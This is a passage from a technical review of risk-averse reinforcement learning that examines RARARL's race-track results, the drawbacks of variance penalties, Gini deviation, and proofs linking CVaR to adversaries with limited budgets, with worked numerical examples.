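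The random test on the race track avoids the problem of a familiar adversary. If anything, it favours the drivers trained with random actions, because they practised under the same kind of interference. RARARL still scores higher, at −0.1 against their −0.4 and −1.0. Familiarity with the test adversary therefore cannot explain all of RARARL's advantage, though it could explain much of the gap in the adversarial column.

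### Best results from noisy training

The table reports what Pan and colleagues call the "average best" catastrophe reward. They tested the drivers at many points during training and plotted the results as curves, so "best" probably refers to the highest point each driver reached. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements makes a driver look safer than it is. If a driver crashes in 10 per cent of episodes and the experimenters test it at ten points in training, with 20 episodes each time, there is about a 73 per cent chance that at least one test shows no crashes.

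All six drivers benefit from this selection, so it does not by itself explain why one does better than another. The table gives no confidence intervals or number of training runs, so small differences are hard to interpret. Without interference, for example, RARARL scores −0.08 and the driver trained with random actions scores −0.10. If each episode has at most one penalty, these scores correspond to failures in 3.2 and 4 per cent of episodes. That gap would reach twice its standard error only with more than 4,000 test episodes per driver.

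Even large gaps can come from differences between training runs. Wu and colleagues trained each method five times and reported the spread. On a task where a simulated walker has to run, RACER averaged 300 against newly trained adversaries and RARL averaged 258, with standard deviations of about 47 and 50, so the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. On a one-legged balancing task, RACER's standard deviation was as large as its average score. The race-track experiment used a different task and learning algorithm, so these numbers do not apply to it, but they show why one table without a measure of spread is weak evidence.

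The experiment also trained and tested each driver on only one speedway, without traffic. The three tests differ only in the interference with the controls: none, random actions, or actions chosen by an adversary. They do not show whether a driver trained this way would stay off the walls on a track with sharper bends or avoid another car.

### Speed and progress

A driver can lower its crash rate by driving slowly. The penalty for being stuck discourages stopping altogether, but a car that crawls could still get a perfect catastrophe score.

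Pan and colleagues also used two rewards on which a driver that was safe only because it was slow would score poorly. The first, total progress, is the formula above without the catastrophe penalty. The second, pure progress, also leaves out the term for distance from the centre line. They consider pure progress more realistic because a real car does not always need to be in the middle of the road.

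They plotted both rewards for all six drivers in all three tests, but the table covers only catastrophes. In their discussion, they credit the risk term with better robustness but give no figure for its effect on speed or progress. The value of a variance penalty depends on that effect as well as on the fall in crashes.

### Later comparisons

A replication by a second group would resolve several of these doubts, but a search found none, and no public copy of the training code. The closest match is ucbdrive's *Python interface for The Open Racing Car Simulator (TORCS)*, which lets a learning program drive the simulated car. Its instructions cover installing and running the simulator on a 2016 version of Linux and do not mention RARARL. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to write the learning algorithm from the published description, which does not make clear how the protagonist chooses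 its actions.

Gao and colleagues chose to have the trader subtract the ensemble variance from the estimate of one ensemble member, picked at random. They also drew the random masks from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, whereas Pan and colleagues report a mean of 0.03, and they added a second form of risk aversion to the learning rule. They compared their algorithms with one another and did not run RARARL, so their results are not a replication.

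The search found no later paper that uses RARARL as a baseline either. Two recent studies of adversarial training for driving, *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) and *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), compare their methods with the same six others, which do not include RARARL. The only one of the six from robust reinforcement learning is DARRL, a newer method. Wu and colleagues discuss RARARL at some length, but their adversarial baselines are RARL and three of its other successors. Nobody seems to have tested whether RARARL still does well compared with these methods.

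One of Wu and colleagues' results bears on RARARL's design. They score how dangerous the walker's current state is from quantities such as the height of its torso, and they compared three adversaries on the running task. The walker earned the highest returns when the adversary was weaker in dangerous states. When the adversary was stronger in those states, training became unstable and the final performance was worse. RARARL's adversary seeks disagreement between heads instead of using this danger score, and the test measured returns instead of catastrophes, but the result is still evidence against assuming that a more risk-seeking adversary always trains a better driver.

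RACER also treats disagreement between value estimates differently. Each agent has two value estimators, and the training objective penalises large differences between them because, Wu and colleagues argue, adversarial disturbances make the estimates diverge. If the same happens among RARARL's ten heads, some of the ensemble variance that the protagonist avoids comes from unstable training rather than from danger on the track.

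## What proofs and small test problems show about penalising variance

RARARL penalises disagreement between value estimates, whereas older research penalises return variance, the spread of the outcomes that actually occur. In small problems, researchers can calculate this spread exactly and check whether penalising it makes an agent behave sensibly.

### The objective and its origins

The usual objective subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average return:

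J = E[G] − λ Var(G)

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much average return the agent will give up for less variance. The constrained form instead maximises E[G] while keeping Var(G) at or below a limit ξ (xi). *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Yu, 2025) traces the idea to Harry Markowitz, who applied it in 1952 to a single choice of investments, and lists a 1982 paper by Sobel among the first to study variance in problems with many successive decisions.

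The two forms can lead to different behaviour. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) uses a small example to show that choosing at random can help when variance is limited. An agent can take a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the limit on variance is 0.5. An agent that always makes the same choice has to take the 0. If it instead gambles with probability p, its average reward is p and its variance is 2p − p², so it can earn an average of up to about 0.29 within the limit.

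In the overtaking example from the first section, a variance limit of about 258 would let the agent overtake one time in ten. Neither a crash penalty nor subtracting a multiple of the variance could achieve this. Xia and Yu prove that when a multiple of the variance is subtracted, there is always an optimal policy without randomness, although that policy may have to depend on past rewards.

### A reward worth refusing

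Ordinary planning methods use dynamic programming, which finds the best action at the last step and then works backwards. This works for average returns because the best action in a state does not depend on the rewards the agent has already collected, but it can depend on them when the objective penalises variance.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis use a two-step problem to show that an agent whose total reward must have zero variance can earn more if it remembers earlier rewards. The agent can stop at once and receive nothing, or continue and receive 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it continues, it can then take or refuse a second reward of 1. An agent that ignores its first reward has to stop at once, because if it continued, its total would vary whatever it did next. An agent that remembers the first reward can take the second one after a 0 and refuse it after a 1, so its total is always 1.

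The best policy therefore gives up an available reward after good luck. A variance penalty can have the same effect. Always taking the second reward gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of 1.5 − 0.25λ, while refusing it after good luck scores 1. Refusing is better whenever λ is above 2. Mannor and Tsitsiklis warn that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses later to keep the variance small. For example, a car rewarded for progress might drive needlessly slowly after a run of green lights.

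The recursive equation given earlier calculates the return variance of a fixed policy, so it does not solve this problem. Choosing a policy is harder. *An Alternative to Variance* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2023) notes that variance lacks the monotonicity that dynamic programming needs, so an improvement in the later steps may make the whole worse. In the two-step problem, taking the second reward after a lucky first one raises the remaining return without adding variance to it, but makes the total return vary.

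An agent that subtracts a penalty from each action's Q-value separately, as RARARL does, would always take the second reward, because neither action in that state carries any risk. That seems more sensible than refusing the reward, but the agent is then not minimising the variance of its total return.

### Why the best policy is hard to find

Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best policy is hard even when the agent's state includes the running total of its past rewards. They do this by translating a known hard problem, which they call subset sum, into a question about variance. Subset sum asks whether a list of positive whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal totals. For example, the list 3, 5, 8 can be split this way because 3 + 5 = 8.

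The proof builds a decision problem from a list of numbers. With probability one half, the run ends at once with a total of 0. Otherwise, the agent passes through one state for each number and chooses whether to gain or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if these longer runs also always total 0, so the gains must equal the losses. Any method that could tell whether a zero-variance policy exists could therefore also tell whether the list can be split into two groups with equal sums. A list of 40 numbers has about a trillion combinations of gains and losses.

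This makes the variance problem NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for solving it would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms whose running time depends on the size of the numbers involved, so they are practical when the rewards are small whole numbers.

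The problem is even harder for an agent that knows only the time and its current state. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that finding the best policy for such an agent remains NP-hard even when all the numbers are small. RARARL's driver has a similar limitation, since it receives four recent camera images but no running total of its rewards.

These proofs are about finding exact solutions in the worst case, so good approximate policies may still be within reach and some special cases may still be easy. But the proofs explain why the learning algorithms described below guarantee only a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves.

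### What recent algorithms solve

Two recent algorithms use the fact that the average squared distance of G from a fixed number y is smallest when y is the mean of G:

Var(G) = min over y of E[(G − y)²]

If the agent fixes a guess y of the mean return, it only has to maximise the average of G − λ(G − y)². Dynamic programming can do this once the state also records y minus the rewards so far. Xia and Yu alternate between setting y to the mean return of the current policy and finding the best policy for that y. They prove that this process reaches a local optimum after a finite number of rounds, and the global optimum if the problem meets a further condition, which investment over several periods does. In their numerical tests, the algorithm found the global optimum for investment and for controlling a queue, but only local optima for managing an inventory.

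The algorithm can get stuck on the two-step problem. When λ is 3, the best policy skips the second reward after good luck and scores 1. If the algorithm starts from the policy that always takes the second reward, y is 1.5. Totals of 1 and 2 are equally far from 1.5, so skipping the reward appears to bring no benefit, and the algorithm stops at a score of 0.75. If it starts from the policy that stops at once, it stays there with a score of 0.

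*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) presents an algorithm that finds the global optimum when the penalty is on the variance of single rewards in a process that runs forever. It does so by repeatedly discarding groups of policies that cannot be the best. This penalty suits a factory that needs steady output from hour to hour, but it does not minimise the variance of a car's total return over a journey.

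Both algorithms also require the probabilities of all outcomes in advance. An agent that is still learning how often overtaking leads to a crash does not have these probabilities.

### Good surprises and the scale of rewards

Even an agent that could find the best policy would sometimes choose foolishly, because a variance penalty also counts unusually high rewards against a policy, such as the rare reward of 520 in the first section. Suppose the agent can choose between a certain reward of 0 and an even chance of 0 or 10. The gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so with λ at 0.3 it scores 5 − 0.3 × 25 = −2.5. The certain reward scores 0, so the agent takes it, although the gamble can never give a lower reward.

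Increasing the prize can make the gamble less attractive. If the prize is 6, the gamble scores 3 − 2.7 = 0.3 and the agent accepts it. If the prize is 7, the gamble scores 3.5 − 3.675 = −0.175 and the agent refuses.

Dividing every reward by ten reverses the agent's choice in the original gamble. The prize is now 1, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.5 − 0.075 = 0.425, and the agent gambles. This change of units affects the variance more than the mean, as it does in RARARL's risk term. The designer would have to raise λ from 0.3 to 3 to keep the agent's preferences the same.

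Designers can easily correct this defect when they deliberately change the units, but it means that multipliers from different studies can't be compared directly. For example, a λ of 0.1 is a mild penalty if returns vary by a few points and a severe one if they vary by hundreds.

### Two independent runs for one estimate

A learning agent also has to estimate how its policy affects the variance. Many methods use a policy gradient, which means they estimate from sample runs how each policy parameter affects the objective and adjust the parameters to improve it. For the mean alone, a single set of runs is enough. The variance is E[G²] − E[G]², and the gradient of the second term, E[G]², is twice the mean multiplied by the gradient of the mean. Luo and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate of this product needs two separate sets of runs, one for each factor. This is called double sampling.

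The even chance of 0 or 10 shows why. If the agent uses a single run to estimate both parts of the variance, it calculates G² − G², which is always zero. With two independent runs, it can take half the squared difference between their returns. This is 50 when the returns differ, which happens half the time, and zero otherwise, so the average is 25, the correct variance.

Luo and colleagues do not consider double sampling a fundamental obstacle, because a simulator can supply as many runs as needed. In real traffic, however, a car can't drive through the same situation twice.

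Several methods avoid the second set of runs in order to learn faster. One keeps running estimates of the mean and variance, and updates the policy more slowly than it updates the estimates. Another replaces the square of the mean with an expression that has an extra variable, much like the guess y above.

Both approaches still have to estimate the gradient of E[G²], which weights each run by its squared return. In the overtaking example, a crash has a weight of 250,000 and a successful overtake 100. One crash counts as much as 2,500 successes, so the estimate from a small batch depends heavily on whether the batch contains a crash.

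### The variance of single-step rewards

Some methods avoid these difficulties by penalising the variance of single-step rewards instead. This quantity, Var(R), gives an upper bound on return variance:

Var(G) ≤ Var(R) / (1 − γ)²

The bound can be very loose. If γ is 0.99, it multiplies the single-step variance by 10,000. Single-step variance can also penalise a policy whose return never varies. A policy that always produces the same sequence of rewards has zero return variance, but its single-step variance is above zero unless all the rewards are equal. A car rewarded for speed would therefore be penalised for stopping at a red light, even if every journey were identical.

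Luo and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a modified Guarded Maze, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal. Every step gives a reward of −1, except that one square on the shortest route gives a random reward with a mean of −1. An agent that maximises its average return crosses this square, while a cautious agent takes a slightly longer route with no randomness. The return variance on the longer route is zero whatever the reward for reaching the goal. But the single-step variance is 10 when that reward is 10, and about 36.4 when it is 20. These figures match a route with ten ordinary steps and one final step to the goal. Increasing the goal's reward therefore makes the safe route look riskier when risk is measured by single-step variance.

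The penalty can even turn the goal into something to avoid. One method of this kind replaces each reward r with:

r − λr² + 2λry

Here y is the current policy's average reward per step. Early in training, the agent rarely reaches the goal, so y is close to −1. With λ at 0.1, the goal reward of 20 then becomes 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, while the reward for an ordinary step becomes −0.9. The agent therefore does better by wandering than by reaching the goal. Luo and colleagues report that this change to the reward prevented the agent from reaching the goal in their experiments.

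### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance with Gini deviation, which is half the average absolute difference between two independent returns:

D(G) = ½ E|G₁ − G₂|

Variance has the same form as the Gini deviation, except that the difference between two independent outcomes is squared. Because the Gini deviation has no square, dividing every reward by ten also divides it by ten, so the agent's choices do not depend on the units. For the gamble with an even chance of 0 or 10, the Gini deviation is 2.5. With λ = 0.3, the gamble scores 5 − 0.75 = 4.25, or 0.425 after division by ten, and the agent accepts it in both cases.

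Gini deviation solves the problem of good surprises only if λ is at most 1. Luo and colleagues write Gini deviation as a weighted average of the return's quantiles, with weights that rise from −1 for the worst outcome to +1 for the best. Subtracting λ times the Gini deviation from the mean therefore gives the worst outcome a weight of 1 + λ and the best a weight of 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the best outcomes have negative weights, and the agent can again refuse a gamble that it cannot lose. For example, with λ at 1.2, a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of returning 10 and a 90 per cent chance of returning 0 scores 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, which is worse than a certain 0.

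The quantile form also gives a practical way to calculate the policy gradient, which would be difficult using the original definition. Luo and colleagues tested the resulting algorithm on the Guarded Maze, the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They modified the tasks so that a cautious policy would be easy to recognise. They report that their algorithm achieved high returns with low variance and low Gini deviation in cases where other methods failed to learn a reasonable policy.

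These results are evidence that squaring the returns makes learning harder. They are weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers chose and modified the tasks to make risk visible. In the maze, for example, the agent meets the random square every time it takes the short route, so it has many chances to learn about the danger.

### Avoiding a noisy patch

Jain, Patil and colleagues (2021), in *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, tested a penalty on return variance itself. An actor-critic method trains two components: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates their value. Jain and colleagues added a second critic for the variance, using the equation:

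σ(s, a) = E[δ² + γ² σ(s′, a′)]

Here σ is the return variance of an action, and δ is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the next action, minus the Q-value of the current action. Overtaking ends after one step, so δ is the return minus its mean, and the average of δ² is the variance, 2,575.

The method provably converges to a locally optimal policy in problems with a finite number of states and actions. The proof requires the Q-values to be updated fastest, the variance estimates more slowly and the policy slowest.

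The first test used a grid of four connected rooms. Reaching the goal brought a reward of 50, and most squares gave 0. One patch gave random rewards with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, so an agent maximising only its average return had no reason to avoid it. Over 100 training runs, agents with the variance penalty learned to take a different hallway around the patch. Their returns varied much less than those of agents without the penalty, and their average return stayed close. However, a very large penalty discouraged exploration and lowered performance.

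The effect on the average return is small partly because of how the problem is designed. The detour's only disadvantage is that it takes longer, and with γ at 0.99, ten extra steps reduce the discounted value of the goal by only about 10 per cent.

### Steadier or just slower

Jain and colleagues also tested the method on three simulated robots in MuJoCo, adding the variance penalty to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm. They report the mean and variance over 100 runs of each trained policy, averaged over several training runs. The table shows these variances as standard deviations, which have the same units as the mean.

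| Robot | Method | Mean return | Standard deviation | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 1,557 | 400 | 1,157 |
| HalfCheetah | With penalty | 1,373 | 100 | 1,273 |
| Hopper | PPO | 1,944 | 812 | 1,132 |
| Hopper | With penalty | 1,624 | 632 | 992 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3,058 | 1,100 | 1,958 |
| Walker2d | With penalty | 2,625 | 959 | 1,666 |

The penalty reduced the variance by 93 per cent for HalfCheetah, 39 per cent for Hopper and 24 per cent for Walker2d. Mean return fell by between 12 and 16 per cent, although Jain and colleagues describe the loss as slight.

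For Walker2d, the lower mean could account for the entire reduction in variance. If every return shrank by 14 per cent, as the mean did, the variance would shrink by about 26 per cent, slightly more than the reported reduction. Relative to their mean, Walker2d's returns varied just as much with the penalty as without it, and Hopper's varied only a little less. The last column shows that, for both Walker2d and Hopper, a return one standard deviation below the mean was lower with the penalty. Only HalfCheetah's variance fell for reasons other than mainly a lower mean.

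An earlier method, which estimates variance from the average squared return, kept the mean close to PPO's for all three robots. It halved the variance for HalfCheetah but changed it by less than 4 per cent for the other two.

### The puddle world of September 2026

*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (Panda, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the second critic. Its main test is a puddle world, a 12-by-12 grid with a reward of 50 at the goal and a central patch where rewards are random but have the same average as elsewhere. Ten independent training runs used Q-learning with different penalties. With no penalty, the variance of the return settled at about 3,000. A penalty of 0.1 lowered this to about 500, reducing the standard deviation from about 55 to 22, while the mean return stayed between about 35 and 40. A penalty of 0.3 reduced the variance further but slightly lowered the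 mean return.

The penalty in this experiment acted on the Q-values, although the reported results are variances of the return. Panda and colleagues used random scaling, which tracks how much each Q-value has moved around its running average during training. Q-values move more where rewards are noisy, so the agent learned to avoid the patch. The formula scales this movement up as the number of updates grows, so the penalty should not fade with experience the way disagreement within an ensemble does.

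They also tried an ensemble of ten Q-tables, each of which learned from a random half of the agent's steps. This is close to RARARL's ten heads. In the puddle world, both versions worked about equally well.

Random scaling and the ensemble version gave different results in a second test, based on data from a factory that makes superconducting wire. Panda and colleagues fitted a model to 58,240 sensor measurements, and the agent controlled the simulated heater's current and voltage. Its reward was the wire's predicted capacity to carry current without resistance, plus random noise that increased near the heater's limits. With a penalty of 0.01, random scaling cut the standard deviation of the return from 6.78 to 2.52. The ensemble version increased it from 4.48 to 5.55 at the same penalty, and needed a penalty ten times as large to reduce it by 44 per cent.

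The researchers attribute this to the type of uncertainty in the task. The fitted model was very accurate, so almost all the variation came from chance, which the ensemble's disagreement measured poorly. This is direct evidence for the limitation of ensemble variance described in the first section. RARARL has the same limitation.

The full results for random scaling in the factory test also show that the lowest variance does not guarantee the best bad outcomes:

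| Penalty | Mean return | Standard deviation | Average of the worst 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.84 | 6.78 | 50.77 |
| 0.001 | 57.95 | 5.11 | 50.77 |
| 0.01 | 56.59 | 2.52 | 52.55 |
| 0.1 | 57.03 | 2.52 | 52.20 |
| 1 | 58.04 | 4.16 | 53.43 |

Panda and colleagues recommend a penalty of 0.01 because it gives the smallest spread in returns. But a penalty of 1 gave a higher mean return and a better average over the worst 10 per cent of runs, so a factory owner worried about bad runs would choose it even though its returns varied more. The differences are small, and the table does not show how much they changed between training runs, so the ranking could be partly luck.

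Panda and colleagues prove that their Q-learning method converges as long as the penalty stays bounded, even if the penalty is a poor estimate of return variance. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that the learned policy has low return variance.

### Where variance works, and why crashes are different

Variance has advantages as a measure of risk. A single multiplier controls the trade-off between expected return and variance, and Panda and colleagues argue that this suits manufacturers because variance corresponds directly to the engineering idea of process variability. The agent also doesn't have to learn the whole distribution of returns. Jain and colleagues' method needs one additional critic, and random scaling needs only three extra numbers for each action in each state.

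In some tasks, it is even correct to penalise unexpectedly high returns. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a process that deposits material on a surface, where the manufacturer wants every component to be alike, so too much material may be as unwelcome as too little. A bus company might similarly want its buses to arrive neither late nor early.

Penalising variance also works well when outcomes are roughly symmetric. If returns follow a normal distribution, their mean and variance fully determine it. The CVaR over the worst 5 per cent, for example, is the mean minus about 2.06 standard deviations. Reducing the variance without changing the mean therefore raises the return at every percentile below the median.

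A rare crash breaks this symmetry. In the overtaking example, a success is 5.1 above the mean and a crash is almost 505 below it. The test problems in this section mostly lack such outcomes. The noise is normally distributed in the four rooms and either uniform or normal in the puddle world, so good and bad surprises are equally common.

The rarity of crashes also makes the variance estimate unreliable. As in the first section, records without a crash give an estimate of zero, but a single crash can make the estimate far too high. If the crash probability is one in a million and an agent happens to crash once in 100,000 overtaking attempts, it will estimate a variance of about 2.6, ten times the true value. More data would help, but then variance would no longer be easy to estimate.

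The multiplier becomes harder to interpret as well. Suppose an action has only two outcomes, an ordinary one and a crash that is worse by an amount L and has probability p. Its score is then:

ordinary return − pL [1 + λ(1 − p)L]

Without a variance penalty, the bracket would be 1. For a rare crash, penalising variance is therefore equivalent to multiplying the loss from a crash by about 1 + λL. In the original overtaking example, a variance penalty with λ at 0.001 has the same effect as raising the crash penalty from 500 to about 757. The designer could have chosen that number directly, and the effect of λ depends on the crash penalty, which the designer already had to set by hand.

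Gini deviation gives a similar result, with 1 + λ(1 − p) in place of the bracket. Keeping λ at or below 1 ensures that the agent never refuses a gamble it cannot lose. The penalty can then make the loss from a crash count at most double. This avoids the extreme effects of squaring, but also limits how cautious the agent can become about a very rare disaster.

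## What has been proved about adversaries and aversion to risk

An agent can learn to be cautious without any penalty for risk. If it maximises its average return against an adversary with the right limits, it learns the policy that maximises CVaR when there is no adversary. This follows from an equivalence that Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) proved in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*. The equivalence makes precise what adversarial training achieves, but only for an adversary quite unlike RARARL's.

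### An adversary with a budget

At each step, the adversary in the theorem multiplies the probability of every possible next state by a factor of its choice, but it doesn't push or steer the car. The new probabilities must still add up to 1, and the product of the factors along any run must not exceed a budget η (eta). The lowest average return that the adversary can force on a policy is then the policy's CVaR at α = 1/η.

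In the overtaking example, the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent corresponds to a budget of 20. The adversary does the most harm by raising the crash probability from 0.01 to 0.2. The average return becomes 0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × 10 = −92, which is the CVaR from the first section. A budget of about 1.18 is enough to lower the average to 4, the value of following the lorry.

In the proof, the probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the adversary's factors multiply the probability of the whole run. In effect, the adversary gives each run a weight between 0 and η, and the weights must average 1. It does the most harm by giving weight η to the worst runs until they account for all the probability. Those runs originally had a total probability of 1/η, so the new average is the average over the worst 1/η of runs.

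The adversary sometimes needs a memory for this. Suppose a car crosses two junctions, each of which delays it by a minute half the time, and its later state doesn't show whether it was delayed. Over the worst three-quarters of journeys, the average delay is 4/3 minutes. An adversary with a budget of 4/3 can produce that average if it remembers what happened at the first junction, because it can then rule out the journeys with no delay and no others. Without that memory, the highest average it can produce is 7/6 minutes. Chow and colleagues let the factors depend only on the time and the states before and after each step, which doesn't give the adversary enough information here. Keeping track of its remaining budget would give it enough.

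The budget covers the whole run, so the adversary cannot make the worst happen at every step. If it could double a probability at each step, with no overall limit, it could make a ten-step run 1,024 times as likely. Training against such an adversary would produce a far more cautious driving policy.

### Planning with a wrong map

The theorem implies that a policy with a good CVaR is also robust to errors in the model of the world, as long as the errors stay within the budget. Chow and colleagues tested this idea by planning routes for a simulated vehicle across a grid with 80 obstacles. Each move added a penalty of 1, a collision added 40 and ended the run, and 5 per cent of moves went in a random direction. They compared a policy that minimised the average total penalty with one that minimised the average over the worst 11 per cent of outcomes.

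A further test moved each obstacle to a neighbouring square with probability one half. In 400 runs on the altered maps, the first policy failed more than 120 times and the cautious policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the cautious policy's total penalty was only 4 per cent higher (18.9 against 18.1).

The theorem explains this result only in part. Moving an obstacle can make a collision possible where the original map ruled it out, but the theorem's adversary only multiplies probabilities, so it cannot raise a probability of zero. For the same reason, no budget helps an agent that has never seen a crash and gives crashes a probability of zero. The cautious vehicle survived the moved obstacles because it kept its distance from them, which the theorem does not guarantee.

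Avoiding very rare crashes takes a very large budget. If one overtaking attempt in a million ends in a crash, keeping the car behind the lorry would take a budget of about 12,000, which corresponds to the CVaR over the worst 0.0085 per cent of outcomes.

### An algorithm that overstates safety

The theorem gives the CVaR of a fixed policy. Chow and colleagues also proposed a dynamic programming method for finding the best policy, in which the state includes the current risk level, defined as the reciprocal of the adversary's remaining budget. They claimed to have proved that this method finds the optimum, but eight years later *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) showed that it can return a suboptimal policy.

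*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) explains the failure. In the counterexample, the run moves to one of two states with equal probability, and the agent has a real choice in only one of them. The goal is the best CVaR over the worst half of outcomes. The method finds a policy that takes one action if the risk level in the state with the choice is at most 0.5 and another if it is higher. It calculates that the adversary should leave the first step's probabilities unchanged, so the level stays at 0.5 and the agent takes the first of these actions.

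Against an agent that always takes the first action, however, the adversary would do better to double the probability of reaching that state. In the method's calculation, doubling it would raise the risk level to 1, and the agent would switch to the second action. The method therefore evaluates the agent as if it will react to the adversary's changes to the probabilities. When the policy runs in the real world, no adversary changes them, and the agent takes the first action.

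Godbout and Durand prove that this kind of error can only make a policy look safer than it is. The error does not occur for policies that ignore the risk level. They also prove that no single policy based on the state and the risk level can be best for every starting level. In their counterexample, starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state with the same level, but the best action there is different for each. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level the designer cares about.

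Another way to plan for CVaR is to add the running total of rewards to the state, using the formula:

CVaR(G) = max over w of { w − E[max(w − G, 0)] / α }

Fixing a number w turns this into an ordinary planning problem, much as fixing a guess of the mean did for variance in Xia and Yu's work. In the overtaking example, the best w is 10, which gives 10 − 0.01 × 510 / 0.05 = −92. Methods of this kind avoid the error, according to *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*. They are slower because the running total can take any value.

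### The link to variance

A different measure of risk connects adversaries with variance. The exponential risk measure, also called the entropic risk measure, is:

ρ(G) = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βG)]

The exponential makes low returns count far more than high ones, and a larger β (beta) means more caution. This measure also equals the worst case against an adversary. The adversary has no fixed budget and may replace the true probabilities P with any others, Q, but it pays for the difference:

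ρ(G) = min over Q of { E_Q[G] + (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(Q/P) under Q. It is zero when Q and P are the same and grows as they become more different.

To see why the two expressions agree, let Q* be the distribution that gives each outcome a probability proportional to P exp(−βG). By the definitions, the expression in braces equals ρ(G) + KL(Q‖Q*)/β for any Q. The last term is never negative and is zero only when Q = Q*, so the minimum is ρ(G).

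Variance appears when β is small. Expanding the logarithm gives:

ρ(G) = E[G] − (β/2) Var(G) + (β²/6) E[(G − E[G])³] − …

Subtracting λ times the return variance is therefore roughly the same as facing this adversary with β = 2λ. If returns follow a normal distribution, the later terms are all zero and the match is exact. A rare large loss makes the third term strongly negative, and the approximation soon fails. For overtaking, the numbers are:

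| β | Crash probability the adversary chooses | Exponential risk measure | Mean minus (β/2) × variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 1.1% | 4.63 | 4.64 |
| 0.002 | 2.7% | 1.21 | 2.33 |
| 0.02 | 99.6% | −270 | −21 |
| 1 | almost 100% | −495 | −1,283 |

The approximation is accurate only while β times the loss from a crash is well below 1. This product is about 0.1 in the first row. In the third row it is about 10, and the variance formula leaves out most of the danger. In the last row the formula overstates the danger so much that overtaking scores worse than a certain crash.

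A lower crash probability doesn't make the approximation accurate. With one crash in a million and β = 0.02, the variance penalty subtracts only 0.003 from the mean, whereas the exponential measure subtracts 1.3.

A designer can also cap the divergence instead of penalising it. The worst average with KL(Q‖P) at or below −ln α is called the entropic value at risk (Ni and Lai, 2024, *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Value-at-Risk*). At α = 0.05, this cap lets the adversary raise the crash probability of overtaking to about 77 per cent, which lowers the average to −382, compared with a CVaR of −92 at the same α. The way a designer limits the adversary therefore matters as much as the nominal risk level.

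### How far the proofs support RARARL

These equivalences support the general idea that training against an adversary can make a driver cautious. They do not cover RARARL, for several reasons.

RARARL's adversary acts on every eleventh step and has no budget for the whole run, so it can choose the most harmful action each time, however much harm it has already done. It also chooses actions instead of rescaling probabilities, so it can cause events that would never happen under the protagonist's own policy. That makes it better suited to finding unknown dangers, but it also means the adversary does not correspond to any particular CVaR.

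The risk term is a further obstacle because the expansion of the exponential measure contains the variance of the return, whereas RARARL penalises the variance across its ensemble, which can shrink to zero while the danger stays the same.

These theorems also have no equivalent of RARARL's two risk terms. The protagonist maximises an average return, and the adversary, limited by a budget or a penalty, minimises it. The protagonist's caution comes entirely from the adversary's power to change probabilities.

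The CVaR theorem also weakens the argument for making an adversary seek risk. Pan and colleagues argued that an adversary that only lowers the average return would seldom cause a catastrophe. The adversary of Chow and colleagues only lowers the average return, yet it uses its whole budget on the worst runs. The budget limits how much it can change probabilities, not how much damage follows, so it lowers the average most by making catastrophes more likely. A designer could therefore get an adversary that looks for crashes by changing its limits, without rewarding it for variance.

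### Training an adversary with a CVaR budget

*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) puts this into practice with a game called ACReL. After each of the agent's actions, a learned adversary receives the probabilities of the next states and its own remaining budget, and chooses a factor by which to multiply each probability. The game then divides the budget by the factor for the state that occurs, so the budget halves if the adversary had doubled that state's probability and doubles if the adversary had halved it.

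The agent sees only its own state, so its policy cannot react to how much of its budget the adversary has used. Such reactions led to the error in the earlier planning method. However, the best policy for CVaR may need to remember earlier events, which this agent cannot do.

A starting budget of 25 corresponds to the CVaR over the worst 4 per cent. If the agent's average against its worst possible adversary is within ε of the value at equilibrium, its CVaR is within ε of the best that such an agent can achieve. RARL has no such guarantee, and Godbout and colleagues call its connection to CVaR "only an informal one". Their own guarantee requires an adversary that can read and change the transition probabilities, which is possible in some simulators but not on a road.

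The researchers tested ACReL on a small grid where the shortest route to the goal runs beside lava and 10 per cent of moves are random. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for falling into the lava and −0.035 for each step. With budgets of 25 and 100, it learned to take wider detours. Its routes were about as close to the supposed optimum as those of an established method that learns the whole distribution of returns. However, they computed that optimum with a procedure from Chow and colleagues, so the benchmark may be wrong.

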